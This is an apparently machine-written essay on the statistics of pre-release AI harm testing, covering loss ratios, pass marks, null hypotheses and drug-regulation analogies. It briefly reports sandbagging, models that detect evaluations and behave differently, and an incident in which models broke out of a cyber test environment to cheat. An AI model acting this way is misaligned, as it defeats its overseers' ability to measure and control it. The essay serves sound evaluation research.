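# False negatives and false positives in pre-release testing of AI models for harm

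## What a pre-release harm test decides and how it can be wrong

Before an AI company releases a model, its staff test the model for harmful behaviour and dangerous capabilities. Outside evaluators, including some government bodies, sometimes do the same. The testers may send the model requests for help with crimes and count how often it complies, set it hacking exercises, or measure whether novices get further with risky laboratory work with its help. Because these tests are finite, their results can mislead. A model that does something harmful in one conversation out of a hundred may get through a hundred test conversations without doing so, while a much safer model may do something harmful in the first ten.

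Whoever reads the results can make two mistakes. A false negative clears a model whose harm or capability is unacceptable, and a false positive flags a model that is acceptable. ("Positive" here means harmful, much as a positive medical test indicates disease.) Factory inspectors who open a few boxes from a truckload have long faced the same two mistakes, since accepting a bad load hurts the buyer and rejecting a good one hurts the producer. With an AI model, a false negative endangers users and third parties, while a false positive hurts the developer and everyone who would have put the model to good use. How much evidence to demand before release depends on the loss ratio (L), which is the loss from a false negative divided by the loss from a false positive.

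### The choices open after a test

After testing a model, a developer can release it, release it with safeguards, test it further, or withhold it. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, and limiting who may use it. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Testers run "maximal capability" evaluations before safeguards are added, to find the worst the model can do, and safeguard evaluations afterwards, to guide the decision on deployment. A model can fail the first and pass the second, because the second evaluates the model together with its safeguards.

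Testing further is also an option, but *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off: more testing takes time and resources, while stopping leaves some failures undiscovered. The British government's AI Security Institute built its testing procedure around this trade-off. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers, starting with light automated tests that take a few days. Worrying results lead to one or two weeks of partly manual work and, if the worry persists, to several weeks of expert probing and perhaps experiments with human participants. The scheme saves effort only if the light tests seldom produce false negatives, since a model wrongly cleared at the first tier never reaches the second. The institute listed whether the light tests meet this condition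 as an open scientific question.

Some estimates of when extra evidence is worth collecting come from outside AI safety. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) replays decisions on materials and chemicals, taking another measurement when a candidate is ambiguous. On a materials dataset, this policy lowered the total cost as long as one measurement cost less than 20.7% as much as a false decision. On a toxicity dataset, the threshold was only 1.18%. More testing is therefore not always the best response to an ambiguous result, even when the cost of a mistake is known.

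### Prompt sets, capability tasks and uplift trials

In the simplest test, the evaluator sends the model a list of requests, and a grader, who may be a person or another model, decides which outputs are harmful. Public lists typically contain a few hundred prompts, such as AdvBench with 520 and HarmBench with 400. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and adapt each attempt to the model's previous response.

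Capability tasks measure what a model can do if someone wants it to do harm. Some are questions with expert-written marking schemes. Others are practical, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a hidden string in a target computer system. Evaluators need an argument to conclude from a low score that a model is safe enough to release. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* sets out such an argument for cyber attacks. Evaluators list the ways harm could come about, each with an attacker, a method and a target. They concentrate on the easiest, reasoning that a model that cannot manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. They then test the model on practice tasks that stand in for the real attacks. The institute considers this a good argument for weak systems, but says that confidence in it should fall as scores approach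 the level believed to be dangerous.

An uplift trial compares the success of people who use the model with that of a comparison group, which usually has only web search. The result depends heavily on what the experimenters count as success. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work itself. An evaluator would be inclined to flag a model after seeing only the first study, but to clear it after seeing only the second.

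### Harm rate and trial

Most of these verdicts are based on the harm rate, which is the probability that one trial, under a stated test procedure and scoring rule, produces an outcome that counts as harmful. At a harm rate of 1%, a thousand trials yield ten harmful outcomes on average. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers try to bring the harm out, how they score outputs, which attacker they have in mind and how they sample. For example, a stricter grader that counts borderline answers as harmful will find a higher rate in the same model.

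A trial is one independent unit of testing, which may be a prompt, an agent run, a complete red-team campaign or a human participant. Counting the wrong unit inflates the evidence. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial. Kaur cites the document that Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model as an example of a muddled unit. Four of the 328 test prompts (1.2%) drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

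### Two rates and a hundred trials

Suppose a developer considers a harm rate of 1% (p_u) unacceptable and a rate of 0.2% (p_s) acceptable. The developer runs 100 independent trials and clears the model only if none of them is harmful.

At the unacceptable rate, each trial has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all hundred trials are clean and the test wrongly clears the model is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At the acceptable rate, the chance of a hundred clean trials is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of flagging a model that should have passed.

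| True state of the model | Verdict: clear | Verdict: flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (harm rate 1%) | False negative: 37% | Correct flag: 63% |
| Acceptable (harm rate 0.2%) | Correct clearance: 82% | False positive: 18% |

The developer would normally decide before testing how high a probability of each error to tolerate. If both limits are 5%, the hundred-trial test exceeds both, and changing the pass mark does not bring both within the limits. Allowing one harmful outcome, for example, lowers the false positive rate to about 2% but raises the false negative rate to 74%.

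A model with a harm rate of 0.5% falls between the two rates, so it belongs in neither row and neither verdict on it counts as an error. It would pass this test 61% of the time. The gap between the rates is deliberate because no test of practical size can reliably tell a rate of 0.99% from one of 1.01%, which a standard with a single cut-off would require for models near it.

### What the same result is worth

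Statisticians describe the strength of a test, and of a result, in several ways that are easy to confuse.

Power is the probability that a test rejects the claim under test (the null hypothesis, discussed below) when a stated alternative is true. If the claim is that the model is acceptable and the alternative is a harm rate of 1%, the hundred-trial test has a power of 63%. Power depends on the question being tested. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a model with a 1% harm rate would show no harm only 0.5% of the time, so a rule that flags a model for any harm would almost never miss it. Comparing two models is much harder. Kaur calculates that a benchmark of that size has only 22.6% power to distinguish a model with a 1% harm rate from one with half that rate.

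The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observed result is if the model is harmful than if it is acceptable. For a hundred clean trials, it is 0.37 divided by 0.82, or about 0.45, so this result roughly halves the odds that the model is harmful. If the chance of harm was 50% before the test, it is now 31%, and if it was 10%, it is now about 5%. The 37% in the table is the chance that a harmful model passes, not the chance that a model that passed is harmful.

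An upper confidence bound estimates how high the harm rate could plausibly be. It is calculated from the test data so that it lies above the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. No harm in 100 trials gives a bound of 3.0%, which is too high to rule out even the unacceptable rate. Kaur gives bounds of 0.57% after 520 trials without harm and 0.14% after 2,100. The second bound is below the 0.2% that the developer in the example calls acceptable.

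### Why "Type I error" is a dangerous phrase

The null hypothesis is the claim that stands unless the data are strong enough to reject it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. Which error is the dangerous one depends on which claim the tester chose as the null hypothesis.

*Type I II Errors*, a teaching page on statistics, gives the example of a drug that might cause tumours. Its null hypothesis is that the drug is safe, so a Type I error means calling a safe drug unsafe and a Type II error means calling an unsafe drug safe. If the null hypothesis is instead that the drug is harmful, the labels swap. In the running example, a tester whose null hypothesis is a harm rate of 0.2% makes a Type I error by flagging a good model, which happens 18% of the time. A tester whose null hypothesis is a harm rate of 1%, and who rejects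 it after a hundred clean trials, makes a Type I error by clearing a bad model, which happens 37% of the time. The meaning of power also depends on the null hypothesis. For the second tester, it is the 82% chance of clearing a good model.

A single audit can use both kinds of null hypothesis. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, test one null hypothesis that the model has no serious weak spot and another that the auditor's search will eventually find one. A Type I error fails a sound model under the first, but under the second it passes a model whose weak spot the auditor would eventually have found. Readers therefore can't interpret "we held Type I error to 5%" without knowing the null hypothesis. When defined by the consequence for the release decision, "false negative" and "false positive" mean the same thing under either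 null hypothesis.

### Wrong labels and wrong verdicts

False negatives and false positives can also occur when a grader marks single outputs, but these errors don't always make the verdict wrong. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 trials and clears the model if at most four outputs are harmful. If the model produces twelve harmful outputs and the grader misses two, the count is ten and the verdict is still "flag". If the model produces only five, a single miss changes the verdict. Li and colleagues treat the two levels separately in their method. An automated grader can supply cheap, imperfect labels, but they seek a guarantee about the decision to stop testing, and they combine the cheap labels with some true ones to protect that guarantee.

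A verdict can also be wrong when every label is right, because of sampling error, which is the luck of which trials the tester happened to run. More trials reduce it. With 1,000 trials and a limit of four harmful outcomes, the chance of a false negative in the running example falls from 37% to about 3%, and the chance of a false positive falls from 18% to about 5%. The tester still needs to state what the trials are a sample of. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider population because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, which repeating the same questions does not remove.

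Systematic error comes from the design of the test, and running more trials does not reduce it. Suppose the test prompts elicit harm at only a tenth of the rate that real users' prompts will. A model with a 1% harm rate in use would then show a 0.1% rate in the test and pass the thousand-trial version more than 99% of the time. With ten thousand trials and the limit raised in proportion, it would pass almost every time, so the extra trials would make the wrong verdict even more likely.

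Kaur has some evidence that benchmark prompts differ from what real users write. By one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled a sample of 9,089 real user queries. But that sample reflects ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, so it is unknown how badly the benchmarks misrepresent attacks.

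When a capability test misses a harmful ability, the usual cause is weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. Other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The same mistake can happen with newer models. The EU's code of practice now requires its signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Models can also perform worse in tests than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety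 Report 2026* (2026) notes this from experiments.

Some systematic errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute warns that evaluators who tune their methods on the same tasks they later score will overestimate capability, so it uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. According to CSIS, in the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models undergoing a cyber evaluation broke out of their test environment and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score earned that way overstates skill at the assigned tasks, though what the models did to cheat was itself strong evidence of a dangerous capability.

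Testers can check for systematic false negatives by running the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the harmful property. If the procedure finds the harm in only three out of ten runs on the control, a single clean run on the new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks the property. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even a reported detection rate could overstate how well the test works on a new model, because a model that recognises an evaluation and behaves differently in it would be harder to catch than the control was.

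## From the costs of the two errors to a pass mark

A harm test usually produces a count of harmful outputs, and the developer needs a pass mark, the highest count at which the model still passes. The best pass mark depends on how bad each error would be and on how likely it is, before testing, that the model is harmful.

### The release rule

Suppose that after a test the developer puts the probability that the model is harmful at q. Releasing the model then has an expected loss of q times the cost of a false negative, since that loss occurs only if the model is harmful. Withholding it has an expected loss of 1 − q times the cost of a false positive. Release is the better choice if its expected loss is no larger, which is true when

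q / (1 − q) ≤ 1 / L

The left side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds of harm given the test result. If a false negative is a hundred times as bad as a false positive (L = 100), the developer should release the model only if these odds are 1 to 100 or lower, which is a probability of about 1% or less. Statisticians call this a Bayes rule because it minimises the expected loss after Bayes' theorem combines earlier information with the test result.

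According to that theorem, the posterior odds equal the odds before the test (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. The developer can therefore turn the rule into a demand on the test:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

Kaur uses this formula to set the standard of evidence for red-team tests. With L = 100 and even prior odds, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower, so the result must be at least 100 times less likely for a harmful model than for an acceptable one. If the developer has reason to put the prior chance of harm at 10% (odds of 1 to 9), a ratio of 0.09 is enough.

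A hundred clean trials give a likelihood ratio of 0.45, which meets neither requirement. In the running example, lowering the ratio to 0.09 takes 300 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.01 takes 573. Kaur's figure for L = 100 at even odds is higher, at 915 trials, because Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, which are harder to tell apart than 1% and 0.2%. Kaur's figure rises to 9,204 trials if the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, and to 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

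### 775 trials at four loss ratios

Now suppose the developer runs 775 trials, a size at which a pass mark of three keeps the false negative rate just under 5%. The prior probability of harm is 10%, and the developer releases the model if at most c outputs are harmful. With the cost of one false positive as the unit, the expected cost of the whole procedure is

0.1 × L × (false negative rate) + 0.9 × (false positive rate)

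The table gives both error rates and the expected cost for each pass mark, with the lowest cost at each loss ratio in bold.

| Pass mark c | False negative rate | False positive rate | Cost, L = 1 | Cost, L = 10 | Cost, L = 100 | Cost, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 78.8% | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.713 | **0.75** |
| 1 | 0.37% | 45.9% | 0.413 | 0.417 | 0.450 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 20.4% | 0.185 | 0.200 | **0.347** | 1.82 |
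| 3 | 4.9% | 7.2% | 0.070 | **0.114** | 0.558 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 11.4% | 2.1% | 0.030 | 0.132 | 1.155 | 11.38 |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.5% | **0.026** | 0.218 | 2.143 | 21.39 |

If the two errors cost the same, the developer should tolerate up to five harmful outputs in 775. Tolerating six would raise the cost again, to 0.035. The best pass mark falls to three at L = 10, two at L = 100 and zero at L = 1,000, where a pass mark of one is almost as good.

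The release rule gives the same pass marks. With no harmful outputs in 775 trials, the likelihood ratio is 0.002, and each harmful output multiplies it by about five, because harmful outputs are five times as common at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one. Two harmful outputs give a ratio of 0.05 and three give 0.25. At L = 100 and prior odds of 1 to 9, release requires a ratio of at most 0.09, so the developer can release after two harmful outputs but not after three. The methods agree because raising the pass mark from two to three changes the verdict only when the count is exactly three, so it saves money only if release is the better choice at that count.

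The factor of five also means that a rough estimate of L is often good enough. At these prior odds, two is the best pass mark for any L from 36 to 181.

### Error limits chosen without costs

Most statistical tests follow an approach from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which starts from a cap on the probability of one error, rather than from costs, and then makes the other error as unlikely as possible. With 775 trials, a developer who caps false negatives at 5% would set the pass mark at three. Capping false positives at 5% instead would raise it to four and let through 11% of models at the unacceptable rate.

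A cap has the advantage that it holds whatever anyone believes about costs or the share of models that are harmful. A regulator doesn't need the developer's prior to check that no more than 5% of models at the unacceptable rate would pass. But every pass mark is best only for certain costs, whether or not the person who chose it thought about them. With a 10% prior probability of harm, a pass mark of three is best if L is between 7 and 36, and four is best if L is between 1.4 and 7. A developer who believes that L is 100 but uses a pass mark of four has an expected cost more than three times the lowest available.

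In much of science, the customary limits are 5% for Type I errors and 20% for Type II errors (a power of 80%). Grieve (2024) writes in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, a review of the alternatives for clinical trials, that these values are arbitrary and often ignore how bad each error is. Grieve's formulas can be used to work out the weighting that the limits imply. In a one-sided test on normally distributed data, they amount to rejecting the null hypothesis when the data are at least 2.7 times as probable under the alternative. At even prior odds, this is the best rule only if a Type I error is 2.7 times as bad as a Type II error. For a tester whose null hypothesis is that the model is acceptable, the Type I error is the false positive, so the convention treats needlessly flagging a model as worse than releasing a harmful one, a weighting few people would choose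 for a dangerous capability.

The implied ratio also changes with the size of the test. If the tester keeps the 5% limit but collects enough data to reach 99% power, the same calculation implies that a Type II error costs nearly four times as much as a Type I error, which reverses the ranking of the two errors. Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, object that researchers who use a fixed 5% limit adopt a cost ratio without knowing it. They ask whether natural resource companies should be encouraged to run small studies of their own environmental impact, when such studies could detect only extreme damage at the 5% limit. An AI developer that tests its own model is in a similar position. With only a hundred trials, for example, a 5% limit on false positives lets through 74% of models at the unacceptable rate.

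Mudge and colleagues would instead choose the Type I limit that minimises the average of the two error rates, weighted by cost where the costs differ. The cost columns in the table apply this idea to the pass mark. Grieve traces the idea to Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley in the 1960s and early 1970s, and credits Jerome Cornfield with a 1966 version that weights the errors by their relative cost. Grieve notes that even Neyman and Pearson wrote in 1933 that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the consequences, such as whether the sentence is death or a fine.

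Switching to the weighted sum does not always gain much. Grieve's example is a trial of a drug for restless legs with 64 patients in each group, in which a Type I error counts three times as heavily as a Type II error. The best Type I and Type II error rates are 3.6% and 15.3%, compared with 2.5% and about 19% under the customary one-sided limit, and the weighted average of the errors falls only from 6.7% to 6.5%. The gain is small because the customary limit implies a ratio fairly close to three to one. *The quest for an optimal alpha* (Miller and Ulrich, 2019) likewise finds that 5% is about right in some realistic situations, but that the best level depends on many features of the research area. The convention is more likely to fail in tests for severe harm, where L may be far from any value it implies.

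Mudge and colleagues also recommend treating the two errors as equally serious unless there is a strong reason not to. That may be a sensible default for basic research, but anyone testing for serious injury has a strong reason to depart from it. In the 775-trial test, equal weighting would mean a pass mark of five and a 21% chance of clearing a model at the unacceptable rate.

### What each cost contains

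A false negative is worst when the resulting injury is irreversible or widespread. Its severity also depends on what the developer can do after discovering the mistake. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it or add a filter, but one that has published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) cannot recall the copies. L may therefore need to be higher for an open release than for a hosted one, even at the same harm rate.

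A false positive deprives users of the model's benefits while the developer holds it back. If the developer responds to the flag by adding restrictions, the model will also refuse some legitimate requests.

A very strict pass mark may also lead staff to release harmful models. With 775 trials, a 10% prior probability of harm and a pass mark of zero, 88% of flags would fall on acceptable models. Even with a pass mark of two, 65% would. Staff who learn that most flags are false may start to override them, and would then release some of the harmful models that the test had caught.

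The cost of false positives is harder to learn from experience than the cost of false negatives. A harmful model that passes may cause an incident that people notice, but a withheld model causes no incidents whether or not it was harmful, so nobody finds out if withholding it was a mistake. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with bail. When a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. The researchers partly overcame this with an experiment in Wisconsin that showed the judge a risk score in randomly selected cases. They found that following the score alone would have led to more wrong decisions than the judge made, and in particular to more false positives, meaning cash bail for people who would not have offended. AI developers make far fewer release decisions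 than courts make bail decisions, so they have much less opportunity to run such an experiment.

### Drug approval as a precedent

Drug regulators can make two similar errors: approving an ineffective drug that has side effects, or rejecting an effective one. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) works out what the standard of evidence would be if it were based on the harm from each error, for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. Approving a bad drug corresponds to clearing a harmful model, so the loss ratio is the harm from a wrongful approval divided by the harm from a wrongful rejection.

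They estimated the loss from each error using national health statistics, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For a wrongful approval, they used the average burden of side effects from medical treatment, 0.07 per patient. For a wrongful rejection, they used the severity of the disease, calculated from the deaths and disability it causes. They also counted losses during the trial, because some participants take a useless drug and a longer trial delays an effective drug for everyone else. They assumed a 50% chance that the drug works, then searched for the combination of trial size and approval threshold that minimises the expected loss. The loss ratios below are 0.07 divided by the severity of the disease.

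| Disease | Severity | Loss ratio | Best rate of wrongful approval | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is 2.5% for every disease. By this analysis, that limit is much too strict for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose from a useless drug, and too lenient for prostate cancer. The later journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives limits of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

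Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards to find the disease for which the customary limits would be best. A limit of 2.5% and a power of 90% would be best for a disease with 17,510 patients and a severity of 0.02, milder than any of the 25 they studied.

In their model, the losses from both errors grow in proportion to the number of patients, so that number cancels out of the loss ratio. Above about 200,000 patients, it has almost no effect on the best rate of wrongful approval. More patients do justify a larger trial, because more people depend on the answer. The same reasoning applies to an AI model if both its harms and its benefits fall on its users. A hundred times as many users would then justify a larger test but leave L unchanged. The reasoning does not apply to harms such as a cyber attack, where a single user can harm many people who never used the model.

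The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now accepts the approach in principle. Its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, lists minimising expected loss as one way to set the criterion for a successful trial, but also says that conventional trials almost always use the 2.5% limit.

Developers of AI models have less data than Montazerhodjat and Lo had. No national statistics exist on the burden of AI misuse, and even the drug analysis had to use the same side-effect figure for every drug. For now, a loss ratio for an AI model is mostly a matter of judgement.

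### When people disagree about the inputs

*Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, responds to the common objection that the prior probability in Bayesian methods seems subjective. It says that the FDA describes the prior as information available before the study, and that designers of conventional trials already use such information to choose the sample size. For an AI model, this information could include test results for its predecessor and scores from earlier capability tests.

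The choice of prior can still matter a great deal. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising the prior probability that a new pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises the best rate of wrongful approval from 27.9% to 51.2%. The FDA tells companies to specify the prior before the trial and to test the design under a range of plausible priors, including pessimistic ones.

A developer can do the same for the pass mark. The next table gives the best pass mark for 775 trials at different loss ratios and prior probabilities of harm.

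| Loss ratio | 1% prior probability of harm | 10% prior probability of harm | 50% prior probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 | Withhold at any count |

Many results lead to the same decision in almost every cell of the table, even though the inputs vary widely. A model with six harmful outputs fails in every cell, and a model with none passes in all but one. People who disagree about L or the prior need to resolve that disagreement only if the count falls between these two. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* raises the related possibility, for science in general, of testing a hypothesis at several error limits instead of searching for a single best one.

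A harder disagreement arises when the two errors hurt different people. The developer loses revenue if it withholds an acceptable model, but other people suffer much of the injury if it releases a harmful one. Suppose L is 100 for society as a whole, and the developer bears all of the loss from a false positive but only a tenth of the loss from a false negative. For the developer, L is 10, so it would choose a pass mark of three instead of two, and the false negative rate would rise from 1.6% to 4.9%.

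The bias can also go the other way. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that a drug company facing lawsuits may worry more about side effects than patients dying of pancreatic cancer do. Similarly, an AI company that fears a scandal might withhold a model the public would be better off having.

In either case, it makes sense for someone other than the developer to set L. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that the FDA create a board of patient representatives, which could later include doctors, drug companies and others, to estimate the costs of both errors. The board would only advise FDA officials, who would still make each decision. The economists think this would make the system harder to game. A regulator or an independent panel could set L for AI models in the same way. It would have to do this before the results come in, because a developer who already knows that the count is four can always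 find a loss ratio that makes four acceptable.

### Very high loss ratios

Some harms are so severe that people may put L in the thousands or millions. In theory, a long enough test can still justify a release, and it needs surprisingly few extra trials. With prior odds of 1 to 9, 775 clean trials are enough only if L is below about 4,600, but 1,444 bring the likelihood ratio low enough even if L is a million.

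That figure is too optimistic because it assumes that every harmful model produces harmful outputs at a rate of 1% during the test. Suppose one harmful model in a hundred behaves during the test just like an acceptable one, perhaps because it detects that it is being tested or because the testers' elicitation was weak. The likelihood ratio then cannot fall below 0.01, however many clean trials the developer runs. At prior odds of 1 to 9, no number of clean trials would justify release if L is above 900. The objection is therefore correct about unrestricted release based only on a count of clean trials.

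It is much weaker once the developer has other options. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that drug approval is not always a yes-or-no choice either, and that their method can assign costs to a larger set of outcomes. Suppose L is 10,000 and the developer could release the model with safeguards that prevent 99% of the harm. Releasing a harmful model this way would cost 100 units, where one unit is the cost of withholding an acceptable model. Suppose also that the safeguards inconvenience users, so applying them to an acceptable model costs 0.2 units.

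Releasing with safeguards is then better than withholding if the posterior odds of harm are at most 0.8 to 100. With 775 trials and prior odds of 1 to 9, a model with up to two harmful outputs meets this condition, although with the same L even a perfect score would not justify releasing it without safeguards. The pass mark is still two if one harmful model in a hundred is undetectable, but it depends heavily on the safeguards preventing 99% of the harm. If they prevent only 90%, a harmful model does 1,000 units of harm even with safeguards, and the possibility that the model is undetectably harmful is enough to rule out release, however few harmful outputs the test finds. The developer therefore needs good evidence about the safeguards as well as about the model.

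## Whether harm or safety has to be proved

The pass marks for the 775-trial test came from weighing how bad each of the two errors would be. Many evaluators use a conventional hypothesis test instead. When the data are weak, the result depends on which claim they chose as the null hypothesis.

### One harmful output in a hundred trials

Suppose the developer runs 100 trials and one output is harmful. An evaluator who presumes that the model is acceptable calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.2% would produce at least one harmful output 18% of the time. This is well above the customary 5% threshold, so the evaluator clears the model. An evaluator who presumes that the model is harmful calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1% would produce at most one harmful output 74% of the time, so this evaluator flags the model. Both calculations are correct, but the data do not establish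 either claim, so each evaluator keeps the starting presumption.

One harmful output in 100 trials is still some evidence of harm. It is 2.25 times as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one, so it raises a 10% prior probability of harm to 20%. Kaur points out that in a larger test, a single harmful output can be evidence of safety, because a harmful model would probably have produced more. In the running example, this happens beyond about 200 trials.

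The null hypothesis also affects how much testing a developer has reason to do. If the evaluator presumes that the model is acceptable, a developer can benefit from a small test, as in the company studies of environmental impact that worried Mudge and colleagues. If the evaluator presumes harm, a developer with an acceptable model gains by testing more. The model cannot pass with fewer than 299 trials. An acceptable model has a 55% chance of passing with 299 trials and a 93% chance with 775.

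The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used both presumptions in tests that expose living organisms to wastewater. In the agency's older manuals, the null hypothesis was that the wastewater is not toxic, according to *Module 6* (2024), an EPA training course. EPA's *NPDES Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) sets out a newer method, in which the null hypothesis is that the wastewater is toxic. The Type I error limit then caps the rate of false negatives, and the agency recommends a limit for each kind of test.

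### Non-inferiority trials in medicine

Drug researchers face a similar problem when an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They compare the new drug with the existing one and try to show that it is not much worse. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how.

The researchers choose a margin, M, which is the loss of benefit they want to rule out. Their null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the existing one by M or more. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for how much worse the new drug is, and reject the null hypothesis only if the upper end of the interval is below M. A drug that is worse by M therefore has at most a 2.5% chance of being accepted. A small or badly run trial usually gives a wide interval, so the new drug fails by default.

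The largest margin the FDA considers is the existing drug's whole benefit over a placebo, since a new drug that lost all of it would be no better than the placebo. Researchers usually choose a smaller margin to preserve part of the benefit. Even so, the FDA warns that a new drug can pass without being nearly as effective as the existing one.

An equivalence trial tests for a difference in both directions, and researchers conclude that two treatments are equivalent if the whole confidence interval lies between −M and +M. *Through the looking glass*, an article on these designs, explains that they need a margin because only an infinitely large trial could show that two treatments are exactly equal. Manufacturers of generic drugs use such trials to show that their product matches the original. A harm test seldom needs to check both directions because it is not a problem if the new model is less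 harmful than the old one.

### "No more harmful than the last model"

A developer may want to argue that a new model is safe to release because it is no more harmful than one already in use. The FDA's guidance does not cover the safety of drugs, but its reasoning can be applied to harm rates. The null hypothesis is then

new harm rate − old harm rate ≥ M

If the old model has a harm rate of 0.2%, the largest sensible margin is 0.8 percentage points, because an increase of that size would bring the new model to the unacceptable rate of 1%. The table gives three possible results with this margin. The upper bounds are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Newcombe's method, a standard way of comparing two proportions.

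| Trials per model | Harmful outputs, old model | Harmful outputs, new model | Ordinary test for a difference | Upper bound on the increase | Increase of 0.8 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1 | Not significant | 2.78 points | No |
| 2,000 | 4 | 8 | Not significant | 0.61 points | Yes |
| 20,000 | 40 | 100 | Significant | 0.42 points | Yes |

A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would report "no significant difference" for the first two results. But the 200-trial result does not rule out an increase of more than two points, so only the 2,000-trial result supports the developer's argument.

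In the 20,000-trial result, the new model passes even though it is clearly more harmful than the old one. The FDA's guidance includes the same outcome among its examples for drugs. A pass therefore shows only that any increase in harm is smaller than the margin, not that the new model is no more harmful than the last one.

The verdict depends on the margin, so the developer needs to set it before seeing the results. None of the three results would pass with a margin of 0.4 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares AI decision models, recommends a smaller margin when a wrong action is much worse than a review. By the same reasoning, a developer with a high loss ratio should choose a small margin, even though this requires a larger test.

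Some rules for setting a margin don't suit a harm test. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, sets the margin at half the effect of an established method or twice the standard error of the baseline score, whichever is larger. The standard-error term keeps the margin from being implausibly tight when the effect is small, but in a harm test it would let a developer get a more lenient margin by running a noisier test.

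Comparing each model only with its predecessor also lets small increases add up. If each release is allowed to be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, the harm rate can rise from 0.2% to 1% in four releases. The developer can prevent this by comparing every new model with the same early model, or by also setting a limit on the harm rate.

A new model can also pass a comparison because the test is too weak to bring out harm in either model. If neither model produces a harmful output in 2,000 trials, the upper bound on the increase is only 0.19 percentage points, and the new model passes easily even if real attackers could get harmful outputs from it. Two drugs can likewise perform alike in a trial because neither works, so US regulations have required researchers since 1985 to explain why they believe the drugs in such a trial worked. In a harm test, a positive control can reveal the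 problem.

*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts non-inferiority testing to two AI models evaluated on the same dataset. Because a prompt that is unusually good at eliciting harm affects both models' counts, using the same prompts often makes the comparison more precise, but it does not make the prompts more realistic.

### Three verdicts

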